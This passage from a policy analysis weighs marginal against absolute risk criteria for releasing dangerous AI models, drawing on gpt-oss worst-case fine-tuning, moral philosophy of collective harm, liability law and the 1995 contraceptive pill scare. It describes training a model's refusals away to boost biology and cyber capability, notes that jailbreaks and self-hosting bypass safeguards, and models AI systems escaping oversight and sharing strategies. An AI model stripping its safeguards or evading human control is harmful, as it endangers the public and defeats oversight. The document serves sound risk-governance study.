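The closest real case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Until then, developers of open models had often estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker can retrain it. So before the release they tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

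They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Then they trained it to do better in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mixture of datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

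Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a high estimate of what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. This makes o3 a stronger baseline than it would be if its safeguards worked, so the new open model looks less novel. The comparison with the other open models doesn't have this problem.

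On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on one test, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and gpt-oss still scored below o3. Neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was openly available but did not significantly advance it.

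The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between gpt-oss and other open models. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to retrain the other models for harm as well, so they underestimated how dangerous those could become. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They note that their scores leave out how easy each model is to run and retrain, which would matter to an attacker deciding whether to switch.

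gpt-oss satisfied both criteria, so it is hard to say which one decided its release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions. The first, which works like an absolute criterion, was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that they could not. The second, a marginal criterion, was whether release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most evaluations another open model already scored at or near the same level. In Case 1 the answer to the first question would have been yes, and the gpt-oss decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would then have considered the second answer reason enough to publish.

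Even the first question is partly comparative. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help that they would not otherwise have in creating known biological threats. Applying that definition requires deciding what a novice could do without the model, which depends on whether the novice is assumed to have access to other open models.

Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis on marginal harm than OpenAI had in its earlier releases, because developers have few ways to intervene after publishing a model's weights. But they warned against relying on marginal harm alone, since small advances could add up over a series of open releases.

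### Verifying what another model can do

A developer that uses a rival's model as a baseline needs to know how dangerous that model is. According to Williams and colleagues, the developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the developer's own safeguards in response would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

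A company may overestimate how capable a rival's model is, since even its own models are difficult to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, the company may have only press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have sometimes cooperated on evaluations, which helps, but they don't do so routinely.

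A company may also underestimate a rival's safeguards. Companies keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider can't always detect them from the model's answers. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to be able to measure a rival's.

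To complete the last step, the company needs to decide how large an increase in risk would be meaningful, which safeguards it could relax, and by how much. It also needs to know whether attackers would switch models. The most likely errors at all three steps make release look safer than it is, and a company that wants to release the model has little reason to look for them.

Much of this is easier when the rival's model is open. Anyone can download and test it, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the rival's claims. Its safeguards also matter less. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but noted that people who run the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. A thorough comparison still takes time and money, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss, and downloading a model doesn't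 reveal who would use it.

Few developers of open models seem to have done the necessary tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none. The other models aren't necessarily dangerous, but a developer that wants to call its model a duplicate will often have to test the existing model as well as its own, because the company that published the existing one may never have looked for its worst uses.

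### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for release assumes that the harm comes from people who would otherwise use another model. This can be true of terrorists but doesn't fit accidents well. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot that offers bad medical advice or worsens a user's mental illness. Such accidents increase with the number of people exposed, most of whom are not looking for a harmful model.

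The effect on accidents therefore depends on whether the new model reaches additional users. Suppose an existing model has ten million users and a new one, equally prone to accidents, attracts four million. If three million of them switched from the old model, one million more people are exposed and the expected number of accidents rises by about 10%, even though the new model does nothing the old one couldn't. If all four million had switched, the expected number of accidents would stay the same.

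Open weights create some further accident risks. According to the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, people can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they retrain it on ordinary data. The framework also says that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many applications built on it, and that a fix helps only if the people running those applications install it. A second open model with different flaws would add to the total number of flaws, but a single flaw could then no longer affect every application at once.

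Loss of control fits the argument even less well. If an AI system escapes human oversight, it doesn't do so in place of another system that would have escaped. Suppose one model has a 1% chance per year of causing a loss-of-control catastrophe, and a second model has the same chance, independently of the first. The probability that neither causes one is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the total risk rises from 1% to 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, 99 times the illustrative limit on D, even though it has the same capabilities as the first.

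The result depends on the models failing independently. If a shared defect would make both fail in the same circumstances, the second might add less risk, because the catastrophe would often have happened anyway. But Williams and colleagues describe how it could also add more, since several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour in ways that nobody predicted. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

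Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control out of their framework for now. They say there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release increases this risk compared with proprietary release. That is a reason to treat open and proprietary models alike, but it doesn't show whether one more model of either kind adds risk, which is the question in Case 1. A developer that showed that its model adds nothing to the danger of biological weapons would still need a separate estimate for loss of control.

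### What withholding the model costs

Researchers can study the internal workings of open models, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to another company, and local developers can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can use them to find flaws in their own systems, a benefit Fasano and colleagues acknowledge even for GLM-5.3.

If the new model duplicates an existing open one, honest users can download the existing one just as attackers can. A developer arguing for release therefore can't assume that attackers would switch easily while researchers and hospitals would have no substitute. If existing models can replace the new one for everyone, withholding it prevents little misuse and deprives honest users of little. To show that release has substantial benefits, the developer has to say what its model offers that existing ones don't.

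Some of those advantages would also help attackers. A model that costs less to run or is easier to set up is more useful to both a small laboratory and a small terrorist group. Other advantages matter mainly to honest users. A hospital may need a licence that permits medical use or a supplier whose identity it can check, but neither matters to a terrorist. Better performance in a neglected language could help millions of people while adding little danger if attackers can already work in English. The case for releasing a dangerous duplicate is strongest when its advantages matter mainly to honest users.

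A developer may also keep many of the benefits without publishing the dangerous capability. It can offer hosted access, give the weights only to approved researchers, or try to filter dangerous information out of the training data. If filtering keeps a model from learning something, removing the model's refusals will not restore that knowledge. Concordia AI and Z.ai describe filtered training data as one of the most durable defences, though a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

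OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biological sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability without the same data reduction, and found no clear loss of biological skill. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering has worked without testing the model afterwards. The result doesn't show that filtering fails, though, because halving some of the data is much milder than removing all the dangerous parts.

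### Conditions for release and for refusal

If only consequences matter, release is right when its benefits outweigh the expected harm it adds. For misuse, the expected harm is D multiplied by the severity of the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe in Case 1 would kill a million people. If 5% of the model's stand-alone risk is new, release adds about 495 expected deaths a year. If 1% is new, the model stays within the limit on D but still adds about 99. Those 99 expected deaths might be worth accepting if the model saves thousands of lives through better medicine, but would be indefensible if it only saves its users a small fee.

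An exact duplicate adds no expected deaths from misuse, so even a modest benefit would justify releasing it. This holds only if the existing model is open and cannot be withdrawn, attackers know about it, and they would find it no harder or more expensive to use than the new one. The new model must also have no distinct strengths that attackers could combine with those of existing models, and its benefits must outweigh the additional risk of accidents and loss of control. If all this is true, an absolute criterion gives the wrong verdict, because blocking the release deprives honest users of its benefits without protecting anyone.

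Refusal is right when one of these conditions fails badly enough. If the only comparable models are hosted ones with effective safeguards, most of the danger from the new release is new. If the new model runs on hardware that many more attackers own, much of its danger may be new even though an equally capable model is already open. And if every additional model brings its own 1% chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe, the existence of similar open models hardly justifies releasing another.

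Refusing to release a model can also be right because of its effect on other developers. If a company withholds a dangerous duplicate, competitors may find it easier to agree to withhold their next, more dangerous models. In that case, calculating D for a single model leaves out some of the harm from release. But withholding could also have no effect, or competitors could take the company's customers and continue as before. A developer that gives this reason for refusing needs some evidence that others would follow.

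A developer will usually be uncertain whether its model is an exact duplicate. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the model adds no risk and a 50% chance that it adds 5% of its stand-alone risk. The added risk to use in the decision is the average of the two, about 2.5 in 10,000, or roughly 250 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill a million people. The model then exceeds the limit on D, even though the developer thinks it as likely as not that release would add no risk of misuse.

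## Whether harm that would happen anyway counts against the developer

Suppose the overlap in Case 1 is complete, so that withholding the new model would not prevent a single attack. The marginal criterion allows the release. Many people would still object that a company shouldn't hand out a tool for making biological weapons, whatever other companies have done. The argument against them has two premises and a conclusion:

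1. An act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes.
2. Releasing an exact duplicate makes no harmful difference.
3. Therefore, releasing it is permissible.

The second premise is true here by assumption, except for accidents and loss of control, where a second model often adds its own risk. The dispute is about the first premise, which philosophers debated long before anyone had to decide whether to release an AI model.

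### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that this excuse would cover almost any crime, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer, so most people don't take it seriously. But Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

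Glover first separates acts that make no difference from acts whose effects are too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch, as before.

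A developer whose model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe is like one of these bandits. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the release adds ten expected deaths a year, and the small probability doesn't justify treating them as zero. An exact duplicate of an existing model adds no risk, much as an extra vote changes nothing for a candidate who has already won by thousands, so there is no harm to divide.

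For acts of this kind, Glover recommends looking for side effects. The scientist who refuses the weapons job could do more useful research instead. His refusal might make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover also thinks that acts of moral independence help weaken social pressure in general. A leading AI company has similar reasons to withhold a duplicate model, because other developers and governments would notice. But side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support and little chance of other work, and accepts that taking the job might then be right. A small developer whose refusal nobody would notice is in a similar position.

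Some people would refuse even then. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might come into the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, all twenty die. A developer that withholds an exact duplicate on principle doesn't cause deaths so directly, but patients who would have benefited from the model lose that benefit.

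### Harm that a group does together

Derek Parfit rejects the first premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people shooting him at the same moment, where either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, given what the other does, so the premise implies that neither acts wrongly. Parfit finds this absurd and proposes that an act can be wrong, even if it harms no one, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

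This proposal needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Parfit would have survived if both killers and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Parfit tests the definition on two cases. In both, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first case, Y would have killed him anyway, so the victim would have lived only if both X and Y had acted differently. Both belong to the group, and both act wrongly. In the second case, Y kills him only because he is about to die anyway and killing him is the only way to save someone else's life. X is then solely responsible, since Y would not have killed the victim if X hadn't poisoned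 him, and Parfit thinks Y does what he ought to do.

Under this test, the verdict on Case 1 depends on why the second developer published its model. If it would have published even if no similar model had been open, it belongs to the group that caused the harm. If it published only because the danger already existed, and did so to help honest users, it resembles Y in the second poisoning. Two companies could therefore publish identical models in identical circumstances, and only one of them would act wrongly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which, unless the companies had said in advance when they would publish.

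Parfit later changed his mind. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) distinguishes what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. He now held that, given all the facts, the two killers act wrongly together but neither acts wrongly individually. Whether each killer deserves blame depends on what that killer believed and intended.

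If Parfit is right, the question of whether the harm counts against the developer is three questions: what one developer should do given what others have done, what rule all developers should follow, and who is to blame after a catastrophe.

### What one developer should do given the others

The marginal verdict is most convincing here. Parfit supports it with an example about a rescue. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people are already available, and you could save ten others elsewhere. If you join the four, you save no additional miners and leave the ten to die, even though you could claim a fifth of the credit for the rescue, or twenty lives.

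A developer can make the same mistake about harm. Suppose an exact duplicate would save 200 lives a year through better medicine in a language that the existing model handles badly. If the developer counts a share of the danger from existing models against its own release, it may withhold the model. That would prevent no attacks, and 200 people whom the model could have saved would die each year.

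The best reply is that a real developer is never certain of complete overlap, and Parfit argues that people should not ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer who ignored a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people would make a serious mistake. With the invented figures for Case 1, if the developer thinks there is even a 1% chance that all of its model's stand-alone risk is new, release adds about 99 expected deaths a year. Saving 200 lives would still justify that, but saving 50 would not. But Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes Parfit's appeal to expected consequences when one person's choice seems to make no difference.

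This reply keeps the marginal criterion and only corrects the estimate of added risk. Someone who wants the developer to refuse even when the added risk is zero needs another reason, such as not wanting to take part in a harmful practice. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that such reasons can only add to an explanation of how one person's act could help, which must come first. With an exact duplicate, that explanation would have to rely on side effects, such as the influence of a refusal on other companies.

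### What rule all developers should follow

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* is mainly about rules. Its author says he is criticizing the way institutions use marginal risk to justify unacceptable dangers, not particular people's reasons for their work. His example is a careless laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The laboratory has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic, and he thinks a second careless laboratory obviously doesn't excuse the first.

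He is right about the laboratory, but the example doesn't test the no-difference argument. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of a pandemic in a year is 11.4% with one laboratory and 21.4% with both. The second adds 10 percentage points, so any sensible marginal criterion would also require closing it. A closer parallel to an exact duplicate would be a laboratory that caused only pandemics another laboratory would have caused anyway. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity occasionally treat the added risk as fairly low when several laboratories already work with the same virus. They add that such research is strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI.

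The author's objection about cooperation is stronger. He argues that developers should be agreeing not to build unacceptably dangerous systems, and that a norm of judging each system by what it adds makes such agreement harder. For example, suppose two developers can each publish a model with the same dangerous capability, and no such model is open yet. As in Case 1, the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if neither publishes and 1 in 100 if at least one does. The catastrophe would kill a million people. Each model would save 200 lives a year, and the two would save different patients. The table gives the expected deaths per year minus the lives saved.

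| | The other developer withholds | The other developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| This developer withholds | 100 | 9,800 |
| This developer publishes | 9,800 | 9,600 |

A developer that is sure the other will publish should publish too, because 9,600 is lower than 9,800. If both reason this way, the result is 96 times worse than if both had withheld. Parfit compares this to standing on the lower of two peaks, where neither person can get higher by moving alone. He thinks that people who all want the best outcome, and know this about each other, will usually choose it. Competing companies have less reason to trust each other, so they could be helped by a binding rule such as an absolute ceiling on stand-alone risk, which would stop both releases.

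The author also argues that even if one developer's marginal risk is only a third to a tenth of the total, that is still an unacceptable probability of human extinction. The participant who replied with the example of three developers also allowed for the chance that an AI system turns out safe. In the full calculation, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned its system by the time it is built, so that it doesn't. The first superintelligence decides the outcome for everybody, because an aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from following.

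With three developers, the 99.2% chance that at least one succeeds, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first system is misaligned, gives an 89.28% chance of catastrophe. The same calculation works for smaller numbers of developers:

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer therefore adds far less than a third of the total. The author accepted the correction and said his estimate works better when each risk is small. For example, if each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 2.97% and the third would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. One developer's contribution looks especially small when catastrophe is already very likely. If all three were certain to build a superintelligence, the chance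 of catastrophe would be 90%, and the third developer would add nothing to it.

Even a marginal criterion would rule out a risk of 2.88 points, which is 288 times the illustrative limit on D. The calculation also doesn't show what a rule would achieve if it applied to every developer. Each of the three could regard itself as the third developer and count only 2.88 points, for a total of 8.64. The other 80.64 points would count against nobody, although all the risk in the example would disappear if all three stopped.

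The participant grants that the calculation leaves out coordination and the greater chance that someone will break an agreement with more parties. It also assumes that a new competitor doesn't make the others hurry. If the third developer's arrival reduced everyone's chance of aligning their system from 10% to 5%, the total would rise to 94.24% and the third would add 7.84 percentage points.

But a new developer might also reduce the danger. Another participant says that people work on advanced AI because they expect to improve the odds, not because they think they add only a little risk. Suppose the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system while the others stayed at 10%. If each were equally likely to finish first, the total risk would fall from 86.4% to about 76%. A marginal criterion would then favour the third developer taking part. However, the developer usually makes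 this estimate itself, and it has an incentive to overestimate its chance of success.

Supporters of the marginal criterion have a good reply to the objection about cooperation. If the baseline includes only models that are already open, their rule would also have stopped the first release in the example with two developers, because that release adds 0.0099. Once a model is open, even a joint decision by all later developers to withhold exact duplicates would prevent no attacks. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues more generally that the best arguments for an individual not to bother are often equally good arguments for the group, in which case what is right for each member is also right for the group.

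This reply works for exact duplicates of open models, but a rule also has to work when companies misjudge the overlap or want to misjudge it. Williams and colleagues warn that a baseline set by competitors lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. Glover considers a similar objection to his own view, that most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour themselves, so the results could be disastrous if everyone judged case by case. One of his answers is that a morality can be consistent even if it requires people to keep some of its applications secret. A regulator can't use that answer, because companies have to know the rule to follow it. Since companies may make self-serving mistakes, there is a strong reason to prefer an absolute rule, even though it will sometimes block a harmless duplicate.

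### Who is to blame afterwards

The victims' families might sue after the catastrophe. Courts often apply a but-for test, which makes a defendant liable only if the harm would not have occurred without its conduct. The developer of an exact duplicate of an existing model would easily avoid liability under this test. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI use an example about asbestos to explain why it might still be liable.

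Suppose a worker is exposed to asbestos at five different mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the companies protected him. Each can say he would have become ill anyway because of the other four. If a court accepted this from one company, it would have to accept it from all five, and nobody would be liable for an illness they could have prevented together. Some courts therefore drop the but-for test when several parties contribute to the same harm, and hold each of them liable.

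The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, say that the test fails in cases like that of the two killers unless courts also ask whether an act would generally have been sufficient for the harm. This added question helps with the killers, since either shot was sufficient, but not with the asbestos worker, because exposure at one mine was neither necessary nor sufficient. Parfit's definition of a group is also hard to apply to the worker. He would have stayed healthy if any four of the companies had protected him, so five groups tie for the smallest. A court can avoid this problem by asking only whether each company contributed to the exposure.

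The asbestos example doesn't fit Case 1 perfectly, because all five mines exposed the worker but a terrorist may use only one model. If he used the older one, the developer of the duplicate contributed nothing to the attack, and the asbestos reasoning gives no reason to hold it liable. If he used the duplicate, its developer supplied the tool and can only argue that he would otherwise have used another. Williams and colleagues suggest a closer match, in which several models contribute to sexual images made of one person without her consent. They also think a company is more exposed to liability if it recognised a risk and took precautions, then weakened them because of a competitor, since it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They don't attempt a full legal analysis.

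Moral blame doesn't depend on the but-for test either. If each of the two killers intended to kill and didn't know about the other, Parfit sees no injustice in punishing both as severely as a successful murderer. He adds that they don't deserve half the blame each, because there is no fixed amount to divide. A developer that was willing to cause the danger itself can't claim much credit if another developer happened to cause it first.

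A developer's best defence is that it had good evidence of complete overlap and released the model to help people. It then resembles Y in the second poisoning, who does nothing wrong. Even someone who disapproves of the developer should be careful about inferring that it decided wrongly. Glover points out that we can admire someone's character for refusing to do something terrible and still think the refusal was a mistake. Similarly, a developer with bad motives may have made a harmless release.

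Liability also affects what companies do before any harm occurs. In the example with two developers, if each expects a court to excuse it because the other published too, neither has a legal reason to hold back while the harm can still be avoided. Expecting to be held liable regardless of what the other does would give both a reason to hold back. A court may therefore be right to reject the no-difference defence even when the harm would have happened anyway.

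## A low-risk model that multiplies a tiny baseline

In Case 2, a release raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. A critic could say that the model makes the catastrophe a hundred times more likely, the developer could answer that it would still happen only about once in a million years, and they would both be right.

### The ratio against the other quantities

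The model is well within the illustrative limits on total risk (W), stand-alone risk (S) and added risk (D). It exceeds only the limit of 2 on the risk ratio (R).

Doubling a baseline of 1 in 10,000 adds 1 in 10,000, so the limits on D and R are equally strict there. The limit on D is stricter at higher baselines, and the limit on R is stricter at lower ones. At the baseline in Case 2, the largest increase the limit on R allows is one ten-thousandth of what the limit on D allows, which is too small for any test to detect.

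A model that multiplies a small baseline can also fail on added risk. In an invented variant of Case 2, which is also invented, the probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000. The total is half the ceiling, so the model passes the absolute criterion, but it fails the marginal one because the added risk is almost five times the limit.

| Quantity and illustrative limit | Case 2 | Variant |
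|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability before release | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Total risk W, at most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million: accept | 5 in 10,000: accept |
| Added risk D, at most 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million: accept | 4.9 in 10,000: reject |
| Risk ratio R, at most 2 | 100: reject | 50: reject |

In the variant, the absolute criterion conflicts with both forms of the marginal criterion. The variant's ratio is half that of Case 2, but it adds about 495 times as much risk, so a regulator that ranked the two releases by ratio would put them in the wrong order.

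### The contraceptive pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills increased the risk of thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot in a vessel, by 100% compared with the previous generation. According to Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer in *Risk Communication*, 190,000 letters carried this figure to doctors, pharmacists and public health directors, and the media reported it too. Many women stopped taking the pill.

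*Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pill had a thrombosis, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer one. The risk doubled, but the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000.

Stopping the pill could also increase the risk of a clot. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the risk at about 2 in 20,000 for women not on the pill, 3 in 20,000 on the older pill, 6 in 20,000 on the newer pill and 12 in 20,000 during pregnancy. A woman on the newer pill would have halved her risk by switching to the older one, but doubled it if she stopped taking the pill and became pregnant.

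In 1996, 177,225 women in England and Wales had abortions, according to official figures in The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare*. That was over 13,500 more than the year before and the first rise in five years. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer report about 26,000 additional conceptions. At the clot rates they give, 26,000 full pregnancies would cause about 16 clots, compared with 8 if the same women had stayed on the newer pill. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that the additional abortions cost the National Health Service £4–6 million.

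Nobody can prove that the warning caused the increase. Ann Furedi, then director of the Birth Control Trust, acknowledged this to The Independent but said there was no other convincing explanation.

Later evidence supported the ratio but not the baseline. The UK medicines regulator's *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014) puts the risk with the newer pills at 1.5 to 2 times that with the older ones. It estimates 5 to 7 clots a year per 10,000 women on the older pills and 9 to 12 on the newer ones. The added risk is therefore about three times what the 1995 figures implied, even though the ratio hardly changed. The regulator thinks the baseline is higher than earlier estimates probably because of better diagnosis and reporting and more obesity. It still called the risk small and told women they didn't need to change pills.

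A percentage can also make an increase look smaller than it is. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer point out that 19,997 in 20,000 women on the older pill have no clot, compared with 19,994 on the newer one, a difference of 0.015%. Similarly, the model in Case 2 reduces the chance of a year without the catastrophe by about 0.0001%. A developer that advertised this percentage would be no more informative than a critic who mentioned only the hundredfold increase. The probability changes by 1 in a million whether we count catastrophes or years without them.

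The comparison with the pill is limited because catastrophes that happen once in 100 million years, unlike blood clots, are too rare to count. This makes the ratio harder to dismiss in Case 2.

### Reasons to heed a large ratio

The baseline may be wrong. Koessler and colleagues say that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and very small probabilities are especially easy to underestimate. Suppose an analyst assumes that an attacker must overcome four obstacles, with a 1 in 100 chance at each, and multiplies these chances to get 1 in 100 million. If anyone skilled enough to overcome the first obstacle has an even chance at each of the others, the true probability is 1 in 800.

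The historical record is too short to correct such a mistake. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound on that risk. But the bound is loose, because even fifty years without an attack would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability of almost 6%.

If the baseline in Case 2 is really 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the estimate, and the model still multiplies it by 100, the total risk is 1 in 1,000. The added risk is also about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times its limit.

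This is a good reason to be careful, but it is an argument about added risk. The model exceeds the limit on D only if the true baseline is more than about 101 times the estimate, so a regulator can ask how likely such a large error is. If the estimate has a 1% chance of being a thousand times too low and is otherwise correct, the expected added risk is about 1 in 90,000, well within the limit. If the chance is 10%, the expected added risk is almost exactly at the limit. A 10% chance is plausible for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the model clearly passes only if someone has estimated the baseline carefully.

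How the analyst arrived at the ratio also matters. If testers measured a hundredfold improvement in people's success, a higher baseline means a proportionally higher added risk. But if the analyst guessed the risk before and after release and divided the second guess by the first, the ratio is no more reliable than the guesses. If only the guess for the risk before release was too low, the model adds less risk than the analyst thought.

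A large ratio may also attract more attackers, because people who had dismissed an attack as hopeless may reconsider if a model makes success much more likely. An uplift study can't measure this effect, since the researchers decide how many people attempt the task. SaferAI's method estimates the chance of success separately from the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. SaferAI's researchers expect that a higher chance of success could draw in more attackers, but the method doesn't yet model this.

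Including the additional attempts in the estimate of D answers this objection. If the ratio of 100 in Case 2 reflects only a better chance of success, the number of attempts would also have to grow about a hundredfold before the added risk reached its limit. Whether this could happen depends on why the baseline is low. A better tool will lead few people to try if hardly anyone wants to cause the catastrophe, but the number of attempts could grow quickly if thousands of people want to cause it and only the difficulty stops them.

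Finally, a large jump may be the first sign of a trend. Suppose the next two models each multiply the risk by 100 again, raising the total from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 and then to 1 in 100. The next model would add 0.99 in 10,000, just within the limit on D, and the one after that would add 99 in 10,000, which is 99 times the limit. A regulator that looked only at added risk would have approved both the current model and the next one before it saw a problem, though the ratio was 100 from the start.

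But a limit on D would still stop the third model in this sequence if somebody tests it before release. Rejecting the first model wouldn't stop the trend if the trend comes from progress across the industry. There may also be no second jump, for example if the first model removes one obstacle and the remaining ones are physical. A hundredfold increase is therefore a good reason to test the next model early and to start on defences that take years to build, such as vaccines. It is a weaker reason to block the model that caused it, unless later developers would build directly on that model's published weights.

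### Severity

Whether a probability of 1 in a million is a low risk depends on how many people would die. If the catastrophe in Case 2 would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is about 0.01 a year, or one death a century. If it would kill everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people, the expected number is about 8,000 a year.

The illustrative limit on D doesn't account for this. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths a year. The last column of the table shows the added risk that would produce the same number of expected deaths for other catastrophes.

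| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Expected deaths a year added in Case 2 | Added yearly probability that gives 100 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | about 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | about 8,000 | 1 in 80 million |

By this standard, the model in Case 2 adds almost eighty times the allowed risk if the catastrophe is human extinction. The limit on R would also reject the model, but only by coincidence, since it would do so even if the catastrophe killed just 10,000 people. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent would want an even lower limit on added risk.

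A developer that calls its model "low risk" therefore has to state both the probability and the severity. Koessler and colleagues report that other industries more often set limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single pair. With several pairs, a regulator can tolerate small accidents more often than large ones. A single limit on probability treats all catastrophes the same, so it is too strict for smaller ones, too lenient for larger ones, or both.

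### What uplift studies measure

No study can directly measure a rise from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, so researchers can only measure how much a model helps people with part of the work. One careful attempt is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together resembled the work of making a virus. Participants had no human guidance. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

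Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial couldn't show whether the models helped or hindered participants.

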